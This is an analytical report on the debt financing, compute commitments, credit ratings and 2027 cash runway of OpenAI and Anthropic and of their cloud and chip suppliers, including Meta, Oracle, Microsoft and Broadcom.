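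According to the El Paso announcement, the guarantee has a combined threshold that starts at about $13 billion, slightly more than the debt, and falls over time. If Meta left while the threshold was still $13 billion and the campus was worth $8 billion, it would pay at most $5 billion. That payment and the sale price would together be enough to repay the original debt and leave about $0.5 billion. The guarantee protects the lenders almost completely, as long as Meta can pay, but does little to protect the owners' equity.

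This partly answers IFR's doubt. Meta could repeat the structure, but a different company with a different auditor might not get the same treatment.

Other deals rely on Meta's credit without giving Meta a stake in the property. In March 2026, CoreWeave signed an $8.5 billion loan facility reportedly secured by contracts with Meta. In November it was preparing another of about $4.5 billion, backed by chips and a Meta contract, according to Cape Fear Advisors. CoreWeave expected a yield of 7–7.5% and said the loan would finance more than 90% of the related spending. That yield is higher than Hyperion's 6.58%, possibly because lenders are worried about delivery and aging chips, although general borrowing costs also rose between the two deals. Anthropic's $63 billion chip lease has no hyperscaler tenant.

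Meta has also turned to shareholders. *Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company priced a sale of $37.5 billion of new equity on October 26, 2026, more than the value of Hyperion's assets. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supply Meta with chips, had expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of it on the same terms as other investors. Unlike a lease, new equity gives Meta cash it never has to repay, but S&P still lowered its outlook on Meta on October 30.

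## How creditworthy are OpenAI and Anthropic as customers?

Anthropic's own credit is probably just below investment grade. OpenAI's is harder to judge because it has disclosed less about its contracts. Both have obtained far more computing capacity than lenders would have financed on their credit alone, mainly because companies with stronger credit promised to pay the rent or guaranteed the equipment.

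### How does an AI firm rent a hyperscaler's credit?

Van Nieuwerburgh argued in March that neither firm could support large projects by itself. A hyperscaler gets around this by leasing a data center from a landlord for, say, 15 years and selling the computing to an AI firm for six. The landlord borrows against the 15-year lease at an interest rate based on the hyperscaler's credit. The AI firm need not be a party to the loan, but it pays for the use of the hyperscaler's credit through the price of computing.

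We can use the 200 MW model campus to estimate roughly what the hyperscaler would be left with if the AI firm failed. We take the price per megawatt from Anthropic's contract with Nscale, a data center developer. According to Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, the contract covers 460 MW for six years and is worth up to $44.6 billion. That is about $16 million per megawatt a year, or $3.2 billion a year for 200 MW.

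If the AI firm fails after two years, the hyperscaler still owes 13 years of rent on the building. It also owns computers that cost $5.6 billion and, assuming they last five years, have lost two-fifths of their value. It can claim nearly $13 billion in bankruptcy court for the four unpaid years, but it may collect very little.

If an AI firm fails, the hyperscaler can rent the computers to someone else. If demand is strong, it loses a few months of income. If the market price has fallen by 40%, it earns about $1.3 billion a year less than it planned, or $5 billion over the four years. The larger loss is more likely, because an AI firm would most probably fail when customers wanted less computing. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that the hyperscalers sell to a small number of large AI developers, so the hyperscalers, which landlords trust as tenants, could weaken at the same time as the AI firms.

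The hyperscaler faces most of the risk in the early years of a contract. At $3.2 billion a year, the AI firm's payments would equal the price of the computers in less than two years, not counting the hyperscaler's costs for electricity, rent and staff. Payback would take longer if the Nscale price is for more expensive hardware than the model campus has.

### What has Anthropic promised to pay?

When Anthropic applied to list its shares, it had to describe its main contracts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and several amendments. By November 10 its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion and ran to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total had been $895.4 billion eight days earlier.

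The table lists the largest contracts with named suppliers, except the Broadcom chip leases. The Nscale terms come from *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), and the rest come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach |
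| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 – mid-2033 | As above, but Anthropic can also cancel undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | six years | Depends on Nscale raising the money |
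| Google and others, for more Google chips | $125–150 billion (estimate) | delivery 2028–2031 | Depends on delivery and price; not in the $900.9 billion |

The three cloud contracts are the firmest commitments. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some exceptions. The three contracts total $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year spread evenly over their terms.

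SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, will cost Anthropic more per year than all three. Anthropic expects to have all the contracted capacity in December 2026, and will then owe about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. But the contracts' initial fixed periods end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic's largest annual bill is also the easiest to drop. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop these contracts first, since Anthropic says it wants to replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. SpaceXAI can also end the contracts, possibly before the replacements are ready.

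About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, depends on conditions or can be terminated. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, another computing provider, disappears if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its site. These conditions offer limited relief in 2027, because Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the conditional money by the end of September that year.

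The payments also grow. Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments after September 2027 therefore average about $117 billion a year, two-thirds more than in the first year. Anthropic's cash and undrawn credit at the end of September were about twice the first year's payments, so a one-year loan carries little risk, but repayment of a five-year loan depends on revenue that Anthropic does not yet have.

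### What has OpenAI promised to pay?

OpenAI's known commitments are of a similar size, but the public evidence is older and consists mostly of announcements by OpenAI and its suppliers.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | more than $300 billion | about five years | September 2025 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | not announced | October 2025 |
| Amazon | $38 billion, then another $100 billion | seven years, then eight | November 2025 and February 2026 |
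| CoreWeave | up to $22.4 billion | several contracts | March–September 2025 |

These add up to roughly $710 billion. The companies described them as contracts or agreements to buy, but the announcements do not state any minimum payments or cancellation rights. OpenAI's total therefore cannot be split into firm and flexible parts the way Anthropic's can.

OpenAI's larger totals were clearly not entirely firm. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later OpenAI reportedly told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The periods differ, but a company with $1.4 trillion of binding contracts would have trouble lowering its plans that far. Some of the $1.4 trillion probably consisted of options and letters of intent, such as a September 2025 plan with Nvidia for at least 10 GW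 of data centers.

This uncertainty matters to lenders because if OpenAI can cancel many of its purchase commitments, it is less likely to run out of cash, but its suppliers' backlogs are worth less.

### How much of the suppliers' backlog depends on the two firms?

Each share below is the commitment divided by the supplier's reported backlog, which is contracted revenue it has not yet earned. Microsoft itself reported in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its backlog.

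| Supplier | Backlog | Customer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $523 billion (November 2025) | OpenAI | about 57% |
| Microsoft | $625 billion (December 2025) | OpenAI | 45% |
| Microsoft | $677 billion (September 2026) | Anthropic | about 7% |
| CoreWeave | $55.6 billion (September 2025) | OpenAI | up to 40% |
| Amazon | $578 billion (September 2026) | OpenAI | up to 24% |
| Amazon | $578 billion (September 2026) | Anthropic | about 19% |

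If the amount OpenAI owes Microsoft has not changed since December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly half of Microsoft's current backlog. They account for up to 43% of Amazon's. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google averages $16.5 billion a year, about 13% of Google Cloud's annualized third-quarter revenue.

Oracle is the most exposed of the five hyperscalers. Its OpenAI contract averages $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's entire revenue in the fiscal year that ended in May 2025. S&P rated Oracle BBB that year, only two steps above speculative grade. A landlord who accepts Oracle as a tenant because of its investment-grade rating therefore takes on much of OpenAI's risk. Microsoft has more at stake than Amazon, but both have many other customers and could survive losing one.

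SpaceX has quickly come to depend on a single unnamed customer, which supplied $5.03 billion, or 34.5%, of its third-quarter revenue. Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing that quarter, which is consistent with the report, but neither company has confirmed it. If the report is right, SpaceX could lose about a third of its revenue on 90 days' notice.

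Backlogs also overstate how much money suppliers can count on soon, because AI firms pay only as suppliers deliver, and some of Microsoft's capacity is already late.

### Broadcom's guarantees

Anthropic's chip leases rely on Broadcom's support for the chips' resale value instead of a hyperscaler's credit. Apollo, an investment firm, and Blackstone agreed to finance the first of two such deals for about $35 billion. Broadcom put its maximum payment under its guarantee for that deal at $29 billion, according to *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. The debt reportedly consists of about $31 billion of senior notes, which the guarantee supports, and $4.5 billion of junior notes, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

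If Anthropic stopped paying before the vehicle had repaid anything, and the used chips sold for $12 billion, the senior lenders would be $19 billion short. If Broadcom's guarantee covered that kind of shortfall up to the limit, Broadcom would pay the full $19 billion. With that guarantee, the senior lenders would lose money only if the chips sold for less than $2 billion. The junior lenders would lose everything unless the chips sold for more than $31 billion.

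The interest rates reflect this difference. The senior debt pays 5.75% and the junior debt about 8.5%, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, which relays a Financial Times report. The gap of about 2.75 percentage points gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic saves by borrowing with Broadcom's help. Part of the gap, however, compensates junior lenders for being repaid last, which would be true even without Broadcom's guarantee.

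The second deal is the $63 billion financing announced in October. Broadcom supports the senior debt, which is about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total. The remaining $19.5 billion or so is junior debt, whose lenders depend on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips for repayment. Blackstone committed to provide part of the junior debt. Deliveries should begin in 2027.

Van Nieuwerburgh's March argument therefore needs a small correction. Across the two deals, lenders have taken or are being asked to take about $24 billion of Anthropic's credit risk without a stronger company backing it. That would have been a remarkable loan to a company without a public rating, but it is only about a quarter of the $98 billion, and Broadcom supports most of the rest.

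Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic money to pay the rent. Anthropic can issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, with 9% interest that is added to the debt instead of paid in cash (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed $10 billion this way and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $15.4 billion. The notes make a missed rent payment less likely in 2027, but Anthropic would owe more than the deferred rent later.

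The supplier is charging 9%, more than the junior lenders in the first chip deal, even though it has a strong interest in Anthropic's success. The notes may also be convertible into shares, according to 许, and lenders usually accept a lower rate in exchange for that right.

If Anthropic failed, Broadcom might have to pay up to $29 billion under the first guarantee and lose up to $42 billion of notes, a total of up to $71 billion before counting the second guarantee. It would also lose a major customer for its chips. Anthropic warned investors that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). Moody's described Broadcom, which has now supported two such deals, as one of the strongest large technology companies, but cautioned that its risk would rise if it supported several in a short time.

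### When Anthropic is the stronger party

Nscale and Lambda, both smaller suppliers, rely on Anthropic's creditworthiness because they need to raise money against its promise to pay.

At the paper's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, Nscale's 460 MW would cost about $19 billion to build and equip. Anthropic would pay up to $44.6 billion, more than twice that, which leaves a lender a comfortable margin as long as Anthropic pays for most of the six years. If Anthropic stopped paying early, Nscale would be far less able than Microsoft or Google to cover the loss from other business.

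Nscale has promised only its best efforts to obtain the financing. Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that some suppliers depend on outside funding for chips, and that computing capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if that funding became unavailable. The two companies are nevertheless discussing a second contract, worth about $45 billion, according to a person who spoke to Reuters (Holloway, 2026, in *Nscale, Anthropic Talks Point to Second $45bn Compute Deal*). They may not reach an agreement.

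Musk wrote on October 25 that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. He competes with such companies to sell computing, so he has an interest in making that claim. The $63 billion financing went ahead a day later, but Broadcom backed it, so it is weak evidence that lenders would treat Nscale or Lambda as generously.

### Circular financing

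Many suppliers of AI firms also invest in them. In the simplest case, a cloud company buys $5 billion of an AI firm's shares, and the AI firm spends that money renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $5 billion of revenue, but it has only received its own money back and has had to pay for the electricity.

The Bank for International Settlements found that 55.2% of disclosed investment in US AI supply-chain firms came from other firms in the chain. This suggests that outside investors have assessed and financed these companies less than the investment totals imply. The figure covers investment, not sales, so it does not show that 55.2% of AI revenue is artificial. Much of the money AI firms pay their suppliers comes from users.

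Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon show how the loop works in practice. Zinner gives the financing terms, and the minimums are those in the amended filing of November 2, as Sean reports them:

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought in 2026 | about $10 billion | about $5 billion |
| Further financing available | up to $20 billion | up to $15 billion |
| Main condition | Anthropic's revenue meets targets | Computing capacity reaches agreed milestones |
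| Limit on ownership | 14.99% | 12% |
| Minimum Anthropic must spend | $121.3 billion | $110.0 billion |

Even if Anthropic received all of this money, the $50 billion would cover only about 22% of what it must spend with the two companies. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors.

The conditions are a bigger concern than the amounts. Google can defer its money if Anthropic misses the revenue targets, which is when Anthropic would need it. As of its filing, Anthropic had always exceeded the targets. Google's remaining commitment can also shrink by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares in the listing. Amazon's money depends on the delivery of capacity, so poor sales alone are less likely to hold it back.

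Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic, which did not convert into shares because conversion would have put Amazon over its ownership limit. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under other contracts, so it is more likely to be repaid than an ordinary lender.

OpenAI has similar ties. Microsoft owned about 27% of it after a restructuring in October 2025, the month OpenAI agreed to buy the $250 billion of computing. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, alongside the $100 billion addition to their contract. In October 2025, the chip designer AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price, in stages as OpenAI deployed up to 6 GW of AMD's chips and met other conditions. This is in effect a discount on the chips that becomes more valuable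 if AMD's share price rises.

These arrangements have a reasonable defense. Suppliers know more than most investors about how much computing their customers use, and manufacturers have long lent money to customers who buy their equipment. But Lucent and Nortel also knew their customers' business and still lost money lending to them. If a customer fails, a supplier that owns shares in it loses on both the shares and the unpaid bills. The supplier may also keep lending to protect its earlier investment after an independent lender would have stopped.

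### What do the ratings show?

Anthropic's first known credit rating was BB+, the highest speculative grade, with a stable outlook. The Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller competitor of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, issued it in June 2026. According to 许, the rating was for the roughly $4.4 billion of junior debt in the first chip deal and did not become public until October.

KBRA's BB+ is little more than a reasonable first estimate, because it is based on limited information. Anthropic provided its revenue, adjusted operating income and a second-quarter forecast, but not its free cash flow. KBRA also lacked the detailed terms of the Broadcom notes. Its analysts made their own assumptions and used a risk score in place of a full financial model.

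Rao (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*, reports that bankers for both firms tried in September to win them investment-grade ratings quickly. The bankers cited fast revenue growth, large cash reserves and strong demand, according to 钛媒体's *投行争相游说国际评级机构，助力Anthropic与OpenAI争取“投资级”高信用评级*. Bankers earn fees from selling a company's debt, so their optimism is weak evidence of creditworthiness.

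Expectations fell over the following weeks. Blackstone had expected Anthropic to receive an investment-grade rating, but told investors in October that the rating could be speculative grade (EconoTimes' *FT* (2026)). Blackstone's warning is stronger evidence than the bankers' view, because Blackstone was financing Anthropic's chips and had no obvious reason to understate Anthropic's creditworthiness.

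Anthropic then listed its shares in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A few days later, investment managers still expected the main rating agencies to give it only a BB, one step lower than KBRA's rating (Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026)). Seyfferth's *Anthropic-Schulden* (2026) attributes the forecast of a speculative-grade rating to a Wall Street Journal report.

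Expectations fell even as Anthropic was raising so much cash, most likely because investors saw its commitments in detail for the first time. In mid-October, 许 put Anthropic's expected spending on computing and infrastructure at more than $500 billion over ten years. The prospectus showed about $900 billion, although over a longer period. Selling new shares reduces the risk that Anthropic misses a payment in 2027, but does much less to reduce the risk for payments due in 2029 and 2030.

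A BB+ rating would put Anthropic one step below investment grade, and a BB rating would put it two steps below. Life insurers and pension funds can buy far more investment-grade debt than lower-rated debt, so reaching investment grade would let Anthropic borrow more cheaply and rely less on Broadcom.

### Is their credit improving?

Anthropic's credit has improved a lot since early 2025, but it shows little sign of improving in the second half of 2026. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue on them, because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already reserved. At the end of June it had no debt on its own balance sheet, according to 许. It can leave its most expensive contract in 2027, and its suppliers have agreed to provide more money if conditions hold.

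Anthropic's computing costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, which the company attributed mainly to short-term capacity it had bought to keep up with demand. That is a better reason than weak sales, and the share should fall when cheaper long-term capacity arrives. But Anthropic is meeting today's demand at a high cost while committing to much larger payments in later years.

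Anthropic's customers have made no commitment comparable to its own compute contracts (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If sales stopped growing, Anthropic would have revenue of about $68 billion a year, against payments averaging about $117 billion a year after September 2027. It could cancel some contracts and raise more money, but a lender cannot assume that investors would still be willing to fund it.

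On this evidence, a rating of BB or BB+ seems about right for Anthropic. It has enough cash that a default in the next year looks unlikely, but so many long-term commitments that lenders can't ignore the risk of a later default. The case for OpenAI's creditworthiness is weaker because outsiders know less about its obligations, though they have no clear evidence that it is a worse risk. Oracle's landlords and lenders have the most reason to want details of those obligations, since OpenAI accounted for more than half of Oracle's backlog in late 2025.

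## Will OpenAI and Anthropic run short of cash in 2027?

Neither company is likely to run out of cash in 2027. Anthropic raised about $118 billion in November 2026, which would cover its committed payments and current running costs through 2027 even if it had no revenue. OpenAI has a smaller margin. It can cover its 2027 spending if its own forecasts hold, but if revenue stays flat while spending rises as planned, it will end the year with very little cash and will need new funding months before then. The idea of a 2027 shortfall can't be traced to Van Nieuwerburgh.

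### Who said 2027?

Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gives no year in which either company would run short of cash, and neither do the abstract and introduction of his September draft. According to Schneider, he told reporters in September that the financing was "freaking complicated", but Schneider's report gives no date for a collapse. Brown quotes him saying that builders were so eager that higher interest rates would not deter them much, which does not suggest an imminent stop. On the podcast, in the translation by 许, he discussed what would happen if the music stopped, but not when it might. He also told Columbia Business School that the timing of big buildouts is "very hard" to get right, meaning that investors tend to build too much too early. Without a passage that gives a 2027 date, there is no basis for attributing one to the paper.

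According to the paper, the two firms' combined revenue, about $100 billion a year, would have to grow roughly 80% a year until 2032 to provide investors' expected return by itself. A company can miss that target and still pay its bills, so this is not a forecast of a cash shortage.

The closest match to a prediction that both companies will run short of cash in 2027 predates the September draft and concerns only OpenAI. In January 2026, a New York Times columnist predicted that OpenAI would run out of money within 18 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI could reportedly run out of cash by mid-2027*. The article cites an earlier estimate that the company would use up $8 billion of cash in 2025, rising to $40 billion in 2028.

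Two later articles may have added to the confusion. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *America’s biggest companies are burning cash on AI. It’s risky for everyone* (2026) reported projections that five leading AI companies would have negative free cash flow in 2027. Amazon's and Alphabet's free cash flow is already negative, but both can still pay their bills. In October, the economist Paul Krugman's *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* (2026) cited Van Nieuwerburgh's investment projection but predicted that it would not come true, because AI spending would hit "two walls", financing and public hostility. Krugman gives no date either, and he expects the walls to slow investment greatly without stopping it. A reader who combined these articles could easily conclude that a Brookings paper had predicted a cash-flow wall in 2027.

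### How long will the money last?

A company's runway is the time it can keep going before its money is gone:

runway = (cash + committed funding) ÷ cash used per year

The formula assumes that the company uses cash at a constant rate, so it overstates the runway if spending is rising faster than revenue. Alder, the invented company from the first section, started with $70 million and used $50 million in its first year, so the formula gives a runway of 1.4 years. Its cash use doubled in the second year, and the money lasted only 1.2 years.

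Running short is also different from running out. A company with three months of cash left can still pay everyone, but investors know it is desperate and can demand a low share price or a high interest rate, so most companies try to raise money long before then.

The two firms were in very different positions in late 2026:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | about $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
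| Operating loss, third quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Money at the end of September | more than $130 billion | about $140 billion, including undrawn credit |
| Raised since then | about $11 billion | about $118 billion |
| Reported forecast of cash use in 2027 | $40 billion | none |

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion is an estimate. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) says that Anthropic's revenue that quarter was 1.7 times OpenAI's, and that OpenAI's had grown almost 50% from the second quarter, when it was $6.7 billion. Each comparison gives about the same figure. The operating losses are from Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. OpenAI's loss includes pay in shares, which uses no cash.

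For each dollar of revenue in the quarter, OpenAI had about $2.35 in costs and Anthropic had about $1.03. Anthropic's costs were much higher relative to revenue in 2025, when its operating loss was nearly twice its revenue of $4.6 billion (Peck, 2026, *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*).

### How much cash does OpenAI have?

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). That figure could include assets other than cash, so it is worth checking against the amount investors are known to have paid in.

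*Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026) collects most of the figures needed to answer this question. Ed Zitron writes a newsletter that is very critical of AI companies, but these figures come from news reports and company announcements. OpenAI expects to use $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). OpenAI used $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so it would use about $41 billion over the rest of the year.

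| OpenAI, in billions of dollars | |
|---|---|
| Cash and securities at the end of March 2026 | 73 |
| From Amazon, around the end of July | +35 |
| From SoftBank, in April, July and October | +30 |
| From the autumn funding round | +11 |
| Cash used from April to December | −41 |
| Cash at the start of 2027 | 108 |

This is a low estimate, because it leaves out any money that other investors have put in since March. A high estimate is about $125 billion, which is OpenAI's $130 billion plus the $11 billion from the autumn, minus $14 billion to $19 billion for the fourth quarter. The two estimates are close enough that both lead to the same answer for 2027.

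The first estimate also helps explain why the January forecast failed. OpenAI will use more cash in 2026 than the estimate cited by Tom's Hardware showed for 2028, but investors put in $76 billion after the end of March. Without that money, OpenAI would have started 2027 with about $32 billion. At the rate it was using cash in late 2026, that would have lasted until June or July, almost exactly when the columnist said the money would run out.

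### How much will OpenAI use in 2027?

OpenAI expects to use $40 billion in 2027, a little less than in 2026, according to The Information's sources. It has also shown investors projected revenue of $105 billion, three times the $35 billion it expects for 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) calls these figures unverified. The $35 billion figure, at least, looks right, because revenue for the first three quarters adds up to about $22 billion and the fourth should bring in about $12.5 billion.

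Together, the two projections imply that OpenAI will pay out about $145 billion in 2027, up from $80 billion in 2026. The plan works only if customers pay OpenAI about $70 billion more in 2027 than in 2026, which is $5 billion more than the increase in what it pays out.

It looks doubtful at the moment that OpenAI will take in $105 billion in 2027. Its annualized revenue, an estimate of a year's sales based on current subscriptions and usage, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed since September. Huxiu reports that in October the company expected to end the year at $70 billion or more. If annualized revenue rose by the same amount each month, it would have to go from $50 billion to about $160 billion by December 2027 for OpenAI to take in $105 billion that year.

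We can compare three cases for 2027:

| OpenAI in 2027 | Cash used | Runway from $108 billion | Runway from $125 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own plan | $40 billion | 2.7 years | 3.1 years |
| Cash use stays at its late-2026 rate | $55–75 billion | 1.4–2.0 years | 1.7–2.3 years |
| Revenue stays at $50 billion, spending rises as planned | $95 billion | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |

The second case gives a range because it is unclear how OpenAI's cash use was divided among the last three quarters of 2026. If OpenAI used the same amount in each, the yearly rate is $55 billion. If it used as little in the second quarter as in the first, almost all of the cash use came in the second half, and the rate is $75 billion. The Information reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half, so the true rate is probably in the upper part of the range.

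In all three cases the money lasts into 2028. But in the last one, OpenAI would finish 2027 with $13 billion to $30 billion, enough for about two to four months at that rate, and would have to raise more before that ran out.

### Which of OpenAI's payments rise in 2027?

OpenAI has not published a payment schedule, so we have to use averages. Its Oracle contract averages about $60 billion a year, and its two Amazon contracts together average about $18 billion. Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in its latest quarter, including OpenAI's computing bills and the share of sales that OpenAI owes it. At that rate, the Microsoft total would be $40 billion a year. The three add up to about $118 billion. In a plan with $145 billion of payments, that would leave about $27 billion for everything else, including staff and other suppliers.

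The plan is therefore barely feasible with a full year of average payments. OpenAI probably expects to pay Oracle and Amazon less than the average in 2027 and more later, because the bills grow as data centers open. Radar Digital puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027, that would be almost $190 billion a year, more than the 2027 plan could cover. Delays in building the suppliers' data centers would help OpenAI's cash position in 2027 but leave it with less computing to sell.

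### Why OpenAI could still come up short

OpenAI's forecasts have been poor. In February 2026 it expected to use $25 billion of cash during the year, but ten months later the figure was $45 billion. If its 2027 forecast were too low by the same proportion, OpenAI would use $72 billion that year.

OpenAI's sales have also weakened since it released GPT-6.2 in November, which people familiar with the business partly blamed on the model's weak reception. According to Huxiu, GPT-6.2 had 5.9% of developers' spending on one measure, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. But annualized revenue was already flat in October, before GPT-6.2 came out, so the model can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI says its "enterprise run rate doubled", as Dina's headline puts it. If so, either much of that growth came before September or revenue from consumers has been falling.

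Investors have also become harder to persuade. In September OpenAI was considering a funding round at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, then sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. By early November it had raised about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion and had cut the target to $20 billion. Even $20 billion would last only three or four months at the late-2026 rate of cash use. Zitron points out that OpenAI hoped to raise the rest from wealthy individuals and family offices, and concludes that larger investors have given all they are willing to.

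These problems could combine. Suppose revenue stays at $50 billion and OpenAI overspends its plan by 9%, spending $158 billion. It would then use $108 billion of cash in 2027 and, on the low estimate, have nothing left on December 31. Such an overrun is small by the standards of 2026. Long before December, suppliers would probably ask for payment in advance, and investors would wait for a lower price. OpenAI could plausibly run short of cash this way in late 2027.

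### Why it probably won't

For OpenAI to run short of cash in 2027, its managers would have to watch revenue stall for a year and still increase spending by more than 80%. They have good reasons to keep building, as their competitors do, but they would also have a year of warning. If OpenAI held its cash use at the late-2026 rate, it could last into 2028 without new funding. Even with no sales growth, it could do this by giving up most of its planned spending increase and keeping spending roughly at its present level. Some contracts would make such a freeze difficult, and it is unclear how many of them OpenAI could postpone.

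Investors' reluctance is also partly about price. Those who put in $11 billion in the autumn accepted a valuation almost 50% higher than the $852 billion of seven months earlier, in March. At the March valuation, OpenAI would have to sell about 6% of the company to raise $50 billion. Existing shareholders would dislike a lower price, and employees with shares might leave, but neither would stop OpenAI from paying its suppliers.

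Zitron's broader argument, that AI companies' supply of money is running out, has held up poorly since he published it on November 3. Within weeks, investors had bought more than $90 billion of shares in Anthropic's listing, the largest in history. This is mixed news for OpenAI, because investors clearly still had money for a frontier AI company, but some of them may have preferred its competitor.

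OpenAI still has room to grow. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in early December, and annualized advertising revenue has grown from $2 billion to $3 billion. Advertising is only about 6% of OpenAI's total revenue, so it would have to grow far larger to pay for much computing in 2027. Huxiu also reports that OpenAI has reversed its decision to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool, which suggests it has become less willing to turn away customers.

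OpenAI postponed its stock market listing to 2027 and is preparing to list in the first half of the year. If it sold a tenth of the company at half its latest valuation, it would raise more than $60 billion, enough to cover well over a year of its planned cash use. If it had to postpone the listing again while revenue was still flat, it would probably have to raise money privately on worse terms or give up part of its growth plan. A need for new money in 2027 is therefore quite likely. Running out of cash is unlikely, though more plausible for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

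### What was Anthropic's $104 billion loss?

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but very little of it can have been cash. The operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million. The net loss is larger than everything Anthropic raised in its record listing, yet the company still had about $140 billion of cash and undrawn credit at the end of September.

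The most likely cause is the accounting for loans and other securities that investors can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can swap the loan for 1% of its shares. Those shares are worth $1 billion when the company is worth $100 billion, and $10 billion if its value rises to $1 trillion. Under some accounting methods, the company then reports a $9 billion loss because the shares it promised are worth that much more, even though it has paid nothing. This explanation fits Anthropic, which has borrowed from Amazon with loans of this kind and whose valuation rose very quickly in 2026, but it is still an inference from the size of the loss.

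If that is right, the $104 billion measures how much of the company's gain in value went to the holders of those securities. It is almost no help in judging whether Anthropic can pay its computing bills. This kind of loss stops once investors convert their holdings into ordinary shares, as they often do when a company goes public.

### How much cash does Anthropic have?

Anthropic's listing initially raised $81.3 billion. According to Radar Digital, the sale of additional shares brought the total to $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion, and a separate private sale raised another $26 billion. Anthropic therefore received $117.6 billion in new money.

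A low estimate of Anthropic's funds counts only this new money. A high estimate adds the $140 billion of earlier cash and undrawn credit and subtracts about $8 billion for the fourth quarter, which gives roughly $250 billion. The high estimate relies partly on credit, which has to be repaid and which lenders may refuse to provide to a company in trouble. Neither estimate includes the further investments that Google and Amazon have conditionally promised, or the notes that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom.

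### Which of Anthropic's payments rise in 2027?

Anthropic's prospectus makes its future payments much easier to estimate than OpenAI's. The first row of the table is what computing cost Anthropic in the third quarter, and the other rows are averages of the payments it expects to make under its purchase and lease commitments.

| Period | Per quarter |
|---|---|
| July–September 2026 | $9.8 billion |
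| October 2026 – September 2027 | $17.7 billion |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | $29 billion |

The payments rise by about 80% in the first step and by two-thirds in the second. The first increase comes partly from the SpaceXAI capacity (about $3.1 billion a month), the minimum payments to Microsoft, and the chips leased with Broadcom's support.

Epoch AI says lenders will release the money for the first chip deal in about 16 stages over just over a year, with about $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. Leasing the chips leaves Anthropic with more cash in 2027 but increases the payments due in later years.

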